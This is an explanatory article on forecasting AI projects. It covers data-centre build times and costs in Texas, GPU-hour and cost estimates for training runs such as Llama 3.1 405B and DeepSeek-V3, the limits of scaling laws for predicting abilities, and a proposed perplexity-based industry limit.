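Design work is a good way to settle quantities. Abilene consists of eight similar buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of computing capacity and 50,000 Nvidia chips. Once engineers have drawn one building, they can list the steel, cables and chillers for all eight, and after building one they know roughly how long the next will take. The 2024 deal called for 100 megawatts in each of the first buildings, close to the current figure. The builders were less sure what would go inside. That year Crusoe expected each building to be able to run up to 100,000 chips, according to DataCenter Dynamics' *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas*.

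Chips account for more of the total cost than the building does. In its November 2025 report, Epoch AI put the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Suppose a developer with perfect drawings estimates the other $14 billion to within 3%. The error is then at most $420 million, or 1% of the total. If the hardware costs 20% more than expected, the total rises by $6 billion, or 14%. The drawings could not have prevented this increase, because the price of hardware depends on the supply of chips and memory and on demand from other companies.

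Chip schedules can also disrupt building schedules. In March 2026, power for Abilene's expansion was about a year away, and Nvidia planned to ship its new Rubin chips before then. The wait for power made the original plan a worse purchase, because OpenAI would have been paying for a large building full of older chips.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by spending more. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will generate power from gas on site, which Epoch AI expects to save time but cost more. A developer that doesn't wait for a grid connection may then face disputes over air permits, as xAI did.

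### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project. The regulators had to collect details including each project's financing, ownership, water use and expected power demand (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed a study that would decide how much power a first batch of projects could have.

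Companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting, while the highest demand ever recorded on the grid was 91 gigawatts. Most of these projects could never have been built, and removing speculative ones might eventually make the queue more predictable for the rest.

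In the meantime, a developer with money and complete drawings had to wait alongside the speculators. The order set no end date and no criteria for passing the audit (The National Law Review, *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*). Later that month, ERCOT said the audit could take months (KWBU, *ERCOT says governor's data center audit could take months to complete*, 2026). Lawyers advised lenders to plan for open-ended delays, but thought that projects with their own power and no connection through ERCOT might be exempt (The National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

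Suppose a developer knows that construction will take between 14 and 18 months but won't start until it has approval. If approval could take from 3 to 12 months, the whole project will take between 17 and 30 months. The top of the range is now 1.8 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for construction alone. The added uncertainty comes from approval, so more drawings wouldn't reduce it. The developer could start building before approval, as xAI tends to, but the data centre might then be finished before it has electricity.

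### What the building settles about the model

A working data centre limits how much computing a developer can do there in a given time. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's chips can together perform about 2 × 10²¹ simple operations a second, so a training run confined to that campus could use at most 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days.

A training run could easily use much less than a campus's full capacity. Data centres typically draw only 60 to 80% of the power they could, according to Epoch AI, and a campus can do several jobs at once. OpenAI uses Abilene both to train models and to run them for customers. It trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, a number it chose for that one model. A forecaster could not have worked out that number from the size of the campus, which has room for about 400,000 chips.

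A data centre's plans leave the training recipe even more open. The same chips can train one very large model or several smaller ones, on whatever data the researchers choose, and the plans don't include a capability target or a safety test. The data centre may not even be used for its owner's models. xAI built Colossus 1, but in May 2026 its competitor Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's computing capacity.

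## A training run whose size, data and hardware are fixed

A developer that has chosen a model's size, training data and chips can work out the length and cost of pretraining with two short formulas. Forecasters can check the results against records of finished runs. If they know how fast the chips will run in practice, the calculated time is about 80 to 90% of the actual time.

### From a recipe to a bill

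The first formula gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a short word or part of a longer one. To predict each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. They then do about twice as much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

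The second formula turns compute into chip time:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

A GPU is a graphics chip, the kind that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do per second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into the model's arithmetic, usually well under half because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The length of the run is the GPU-hours divided by the number of chips, and the cost is the GPU-hours multiplied by the price per GPU-hour.

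A developer can look up every term except utilisation, which it can measure with a short test before committing to the full run. In NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B, a test of 50 training steps takes about 16 minutes and shows that the cluster processes roughly two million tokens every 12.8 seconds. At that pace, a trillion tokens would take about 72 days.

### Llama 3.1 405B

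Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It had this much compute to spend and ran small experiments to find the best model for it, which pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. (It used the same experiments to predict the model's score on a benchmark.)

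Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta chose. Utilisation was 38% to 43%. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 26.6 million GPU-hours, or 68 days on 16,384 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the actual total as 30.84 million GPU-hours, so the forecast-to-actual ratio is 0.86.

Several omissions from the forecast help explain the gap. The rule of six leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, and NVIDIA's fuller count for this model is about 9% higher. After the main run, Meta trained the model on roughly 800 billion more tokens of long documents, which would have added at least 1.4 million GPU-hours. Interruptions also took up to a tenth of the time. Together these corrections would raise the forecast to nearly 34 million GPU-hours. That exceeds the reported figure,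 so either some of the corrections must have been smaller or Meta must have left some lost time out of its count.

Meta also changed the data mix during the run, adding more mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text, and cutting back on data that turned out to be low quality. These changes could affect what the model learned but had little effect on the cost of the run, because processing a token takes the same amount of computation whatever its content.

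### What interruptions cost

Meta published a record of 54 days of the run, during which the job stopped 466 times. Engineers had planned 47 stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148. A single fault can stop the whole job because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized.

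Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so the stops took up at most about five and a half of the 54 days, an average of no more than 17 minutes each. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Frequent small failures are fairly easy to forecast because they average out. Meta also noticed that the chips' speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day because of the midday heat.

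Larger clusters fail more often. If chips in a cluster of 100,000 failed at the same rate as Meta's, the job would stop about every half hour, and at 17 minutes a stop it would lose more than half its time. OpenAI presumably had more reliable hardware or faster ways to recover when it trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster at least that large. A forecaster who applies Meta's 10% loss to a much larger cluster assumes that engineers have already found a way to offset the extra failures.

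### DeepSeek-V3 and the price of an hour

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. Many people took this as the price of building a frontier model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows where it came from:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
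| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining on that cluster would have taken about 54 days. The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental rate rather than a record of what DeepSeek paid.

V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to only a few of its many specialised parts, so it uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. For such a model, the first formula uses the active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 11.5 times as much compute and took 11 times as many GPU-hours, yet the two models performed about equally well. A forecaster who knew only the required performance could therefore have been wrong by a factor of eleven, but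 would have expected most of the difference if they had also known the recipe.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas to estimate that DeepSeek's training run took about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million. These estimates are 10% and 48% below the figures DeepSeek reported. The cost estimate is too low mostly because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's figures were already public, so this wasn't a blind forecast, but it shows that an estimate of GPU-hours can be close even when the cost estimate is far off.

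The table below shows how the cost of V3's pretraining changes with price and utilisation, over the ranges Denain and Wu use for H800s.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.2 million | $9.2 million | $12.3 million | $18.5 million |
| 25% | 3.7 million | $5.5 million | $7.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 35% | 2.6 million | $4.0 million | $5.3 million | $7.9 million |

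DeepSeek's reported hours imply a utilisation of about 35%. If errors in the two quantities are independent, an outsider's 80% range would run from about $4.9 million to $14.8 million, a threefold spread. DeepSeek could have forecast a much narrower range, because it could test its own cluster and knew what it paid for chips.

Prices vary even more across chips and suppliers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) assumes $1.75 an hour for Nvidia's GH200, while *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.208 an hour for a B200. The B200 is faster, so a run would need fewer hours on it, but a forecaster who budgeted $2 an hour and then rented B200s at Amazon's price could still go far over budget. A signed contract removes this uncertainty by fixing the chip and its hourly price.

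### The experiments behind the run

DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The post-training figure is small partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, which had needed its own training.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, or about $480 million out of $5 billion. Both dollar figures are rough. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, plus $1 billion as one year's share of research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research at $2 billion. If the costs were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%. The reports drew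 on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The cost of GPT-4.5's final run, the largest item in the $480 million, is also very uncertain, but even near the top of its range, final runs would have accounted for less than a fifth of the spending.

The estimates for the two smaller companies have similar problems. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development over the year studied, and Denain and Wu put its final runs at 22.6% of that. But about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out that model's family lowers the final runs' share to about 12%, the same as at Z.ai.

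If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's computing costs too, V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in computing alone. DeepSeek's share could be outside that percentage range. A company behind the leaders can copy ideas they have already tested and spend less on experiments, although Z.ai, which is also behind, doesn't seem to have saved much this way.

Neither formula can predict the cost of experiments. A company can cap its budget for them, but it may spend it all without finding a recipe that works. Final runs can also become cheaper while research becomes more expensive. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

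### Runs of 2025 and 2026

More recent reports show how having to guess the utilisation affects a forecast. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training software processed 1,960 tokens per second on each H100, so the 5.5 trillion tokens of the main pretraining stage should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Crashes and other engineering problems made it use 25% more GPU-hours than the measured speed implied. The team also stopped the run before it reached the 5.93 trillion tokens scheduled. Finishing would have taken about three more days at the same pace.

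*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects similar disclosures, including about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus-70B, an open model trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining on the older A100 chip, at only 21% utilisation.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats 40% as a typical utilisation. The next table shows how well that assumption would have predicted five runs.

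| Pretraining run | Forecast GPU-hours at 40% | Reported GPU-hours | Forecast-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.31 million | 2.66 million | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.6 million | 30.8 million | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.74 million | 0.98 million | 0.76 |
| Apertus-70B | 4.4 million | 6 million | 0.74 |
| EngGPT2 | 0.12 million | 0.235 million | 0.52 |

All five forecasts are too low. Using 30% instead of 40% would have put four of them within about 16% of the reported hours, but that correction is fitted to finished runs by teams willing to publish their records.

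Utilisation also depends on the model's design. In the small experiments in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), it fell from 35.7% for models with one expert to 22.0% for comparable models with 32 experts, which needed 69% more GPU-hours. Someone who changes the design therefore can't safely assume the old utilisation.

A new run can also become unstable in ways the previous one did not. DeepSeek trained V3 without ever going back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Its 2026 successor, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which requires about three times the compute. At V3's pace, that would take 7.9 million GPU-hours. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeated spikes in the loss during training, which returned even after the engineers went back to a saved copy. The engineers found two changes to the training method that kept the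 run stable, though they don't fully understand why these work. Meta had chosen a simpler design for Llama 3, without a mixture of experts, partly to avoid such instability.

A training run can take more calendar time than planned even if it uses the expected number of GPU-hours. Two small versions of Salamandra, a family of open models, took 36 and 49 days of effective computing to pretrain, and the developers expected a 40-billion-parameter version to take about 215. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), hardware failures lengthened the calendar time slightly. Once the cluster opened to other users, every restarted job also had to wait in a queue until enough machines were free.

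### Reinforcement learning has no natural end

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem, used to take little computing. It still accounts for only 763 of the about 53,000 GPU-hours recorded in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a total that excludes discarded runs, retries and tests. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on the earlier o1.

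The calculation is less certain for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A developer chooses the number of pretraining tokens, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text, and its answers can grow longer as training proceeds. To limit this, Khatri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at 12,288 tokens in most of their runs. Utilisation is also lower and harder to estimate. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. The top of the first range is four times the bottom, and the top of the second is ten times the bottom, compared with 2.3 times for pretraining.

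Deciding when to stop is the larger problem. The first reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. After releasing the model, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra 113,000 GPU-hours would cost only about $226,000 at $2 an hour, but the extension made this stage five times as long. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to run each stage several times with different settings because the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining.

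A developer can avoid an open-ended stage by fixing its length, but then has to predict how good the model will be at the end. MiniMax gave its M1 model three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, which comes to 258,048 GPU-hours and a cost of about $530,000.

Khatri and colleagues showed that this is sometimes possible. They described the share of problems a model solves, R, with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

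R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems at the start, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1, it will solve 45% at that point, 52.5% after 30,000 GPU-hours and 57% after 90,000. The first tripling of compute adds 7.5 percentage points, and the second adds 4.5.

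In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. But the prediction required data from half of the run, and they measured success mainly on problems of the same kind as those in training. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at least four times as much as its longest run. Some recipes became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and some that looked better early on had lower ceilings. One seemingly minor change, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer with a stable recipe can thus forecast a long reinforcement learning stage fairly well once it is under way, but can't yet forecast it from the plan alone, which is possible for pretraining.

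## GPT-4 and after: predicting loss and predicting abilities

Once a developer has fixed its training recipe, it can estimate how long pretraining will take and what it will cost. Customers care about what the model will be able to do, which is harder to predict. Developers can use small experiments to predict a large model's loss quite accurately and some of its test scores fairly well, but these experiments are often little help in predicting particular abilities.

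### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised a common form of the curve in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an enormous model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. Researchers estimate the constants by training many small models. If a developer always divides its compute optimally between model size and data, the last two terms reduce to one that depends only on compute.

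Kaplan's group concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann's concluded that they should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the Kaplan group's advice led developers to train their models on too little text. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details such as how each group counted parameters and adjusted its training settings.

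Those settings, such as how much a model changes after each batch of text, matter most in small models. Lourie and Cho's team tried to derive a scaling law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 256, they found one that accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. A developer therefore has to pay for many small runs before it can trust the curve, although small runs are cheap. Training one model with a billion parameters costs about as much as training 65,000 models with four million.

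### GPT-4's two forecasts

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind shortly after it began training GPT-4. It couldn't afford to keep adjusting such a large model, so it wanted to know from small ones how the run should turn out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve it used:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the floor. The constant a sets the height of the curve above the floor, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly it falls. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, without using partial results from GPT-4. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that wasn't in the training data. OpenAI showed the match on a graph but withheld GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

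A forecast over such a distance needs very precise measurements. Suppose the true curve has a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 0.6, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. A researcher fits the formula to three small runs, but measures the middle run's loss 0.005 too high.

| Compute as a share of GPT-4's | True loss | Researcher's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.794 | 1.794 |
| 1/100,000 | 1.549 | 1.554 |
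| 1/10,000 | 1.354 | 1.354 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

An error of a third of one percent in one run changed the forecast by 0.06 and lowered the estimated floor from 0.60 to 0.37. Real forecasters use more than three runs, which reduces this sensitivity. But Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in their data: independent samples gave very different floors, even though the curves agreed closely near the measurements.

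OpenAI's second forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask a model to write short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates of its smaller models roughly followed

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

Suppose the left-hand side halves whenever compute grows a thousandfold. If it is 4 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute, it will be 2 for a model with a thousandth and 1 for GPT-4. Those values correspond to typical pass rates of about 2%, 14% and 37%.

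OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore can't forecast abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the ones a developer would most like to forecast.

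GPT-4 also reversed one trend. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at this as they grew. GPT-4 did far better, so anyone who had extended the trend would have predicted a decline. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%. OpenAI reported no advance forecast of that jump.

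### From loss to a test score

Before pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, Meta tried to predict its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a two-step forecast. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to their loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, adding its older Llama 2 models to extend the curve.

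The final model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its score. The forecast succeeded, but the score was fairly easy to predict. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, so a model of similar quality was likely to score near the flat top of the curve, where an error in the predicted loss has little effect on the predicted score.

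Errors matter far more in the middle. Take an S-curve with a steepness of 20:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(20 × (L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right. If the forecast loss is L₀ but the actual loss is 0.05 lower, accuracy is 73% instead of 50%. If the forecast accuracy is 95%, the same error in loss makes the actual accuracy only 98%.

The same arithmetic shows how a capability target affects a budget. Suppose L₀ is 0.90, the true loss at GPT-4's compute in the table above, and a developer needs 73% rather than 50%. It must then reduce the loss to 0.85, which takes about six times as much compute on that curve. If the developer can't tell which of the two losses its target requires, its cost forecast could be off by about a factor of six, even if it knows the price of every chip.

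Later work suggests that OpenAI and Meta extrapolated benchmark scores further than is usually safe. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models trained with less compute predict the pass rate of a model trained with more. On the benchmark it studied, the forecasts were useful only if the largest of the smaller runs used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For a $400 million final run, that is about $4 million, which a large company can easily afford but must spend on the new recipe before it can make the forecast.

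### Why particular abilities are hard to predict

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed 8% and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. Any one skill makes up a tiny part of what the loss measures, so the researchers compared predicting a skill to forecasting one day's weather, which is much harder than forecasting the average for a season.

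Some of the abruptness comes from measurement. OpenAI had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how accuracy rose across that range. The test also gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If errors in a three-digit answer are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but a forecaster tracking individual digits would have anticipated it earlier.

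A gentler measure doesn't always make abilities easier to predict, however. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, among everything it could write next, rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other answers on offer, as the test does. It fell further when they scored each answer simply as right or wrong.

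To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model did.

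Meta's forecast succeeded on the same test because it predicted an average over many questions, in which many of these errors could cancel out. Similarly, teams in the software projects that Jørgensen and colleagues examined predicted total effort much better than the effort for individual activities. A forecast of an average is less useful to someone who needs a particular ability, such as finding security flaws.

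Even average scores on whole tests are often hard to predict from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend.

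The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between models. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but slower when they measured it on computer code. The details of the test also mattered. A common-sense quiz gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which offered a different number of answer choices.

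The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tests, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all abilities that people can predict. Some irregular curves may also reflect poor measurement. For example, a yes-or-no reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one across a wider range of losses. The three researchers compare the prediction problem to training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult and became routine. Still, a developer can't assume that its chosen target will follow a regular curve, and has to check before relying on a forecast.

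### Where forecasts work

Several methods predict scores better than a simple curve from compute to score. One is the model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues use a ladder much as Meta did, predicting loss on a task and then converting it into accuracy. Another method, the observational scaling law of Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, uses the scores of models that other people have already trained, so the forecaster doesn't need to train a new series. It estimates a general level of ability from those scores.

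According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), these methods work well when many results are available for the task, often one with a fixed set of answers, or when the models already do better than chance. On the hardest problems, small models may all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

Patel and colleagues try to get around this by showing a model an expert's solution and measuring how well it predicts each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step. They combined several such measures to rank 18 models on six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. On tests they had set aside, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect, compared with only 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text.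 In another experiment, they used the early part of a training run to predict accuracy after 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

The 0.81 result is about ranking existing models. A company could use it to choose between two candidates, but not to predict whether either would meet a target, or when.

Loss ranked these models badly partly because they came from six families with different training. Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. If they are right, a pretrained model's data and loss largely determine its abilities, but knowing the data and loss doesn't tell anyone what those abilities will be. A researcher who only wants a better model can still choose the design with the lower loss, without knowing which skills will improve.

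Developers often change the data, which removes this shortcut. A change may also help a small model but not a large one. When Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter model extra training on mathematics problems, the model's scores on two mathematics tests rose by 24% and 6.4%. The same training made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

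In 2023, a forecast based on pretraining covered most of a model's exam performance. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Reinforcement learning now adds much more to a model's abilities, so a developer also needs to forecast its effect.

A forecaster would like to know early where the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues will level off, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to estimate the ceiling. The study, which tries to predict results from a model's size, its pretraining data and the compute spent on reinforcement learning, therefore uses a simpler curve that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling.

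Take the earlier example of a model that climbs from 30% towards a ceiling of 60% and is halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. Suppose a second model also starts at 30% but has a ceiling of 90% and is halfway there after 21,000. With a steepness of 1 for both, their scores are:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 4,000 | 38.6% | 39.6% |
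| 100,000 | 57.3% | 79.6% |

After 2,000 hours, ordinary noise would hide the difference between the models. A forecaster could still predict the score at 4,000 hours to within about a point, but could not tell which model would be worth training for 100,000 hours.

Experiments are consistent with this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler logarithmic curve and found that both fit the existing data almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics scores and overall averages very reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions were more variable for programming and planning. So a developer can usually tell whether another week of reinforcement learning is worthwhile in mathematics, but a plan for ten times as much training depends on where scores level off, which the developer can't yet observe.

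### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development based partly on perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

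OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reveals scores that the company had kept secret. They come from testing models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model scored about 0.76 and began solving open problems in mathematics.

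Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. In 2023 OpenAI had hoped to register predictions for a range of abilities before training its large models.

A shared measure would be useful even without such predictions. A company can measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, before it knows what the model can do, and can forecast it from small runs if the recipe is fixed. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss also accounts for better training methods. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

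However, perplexity misses much of what post-training adds. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through post-training, and a limit based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

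Some of that flat stretch may come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. When Meta moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3, its average token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. That change would raise a loss of 0.91 per token to about 1.13, even if the model predicted each character equally well.

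Companies would face the same difficulty in comparing their models. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supports the initiative but suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of token length. Differences in training data would remain, and are a likely reason why loss was such a poor way to rank Patel and colleagues' models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

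Nobody knows the floor either, so it is hard to say when a company would reach a limit. In the GPT-4 example, the true curve and the researcher's mistaken one differed by only 0.005 at one small run, but lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 requires about 300 times as much compute on the true curve and about 11 times as much on the mistaken one. Better recipes can also change the answer. OpenAI's perplexity fell unusually fast in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a curve fitted to an older recipe could easily have failed to predict that.

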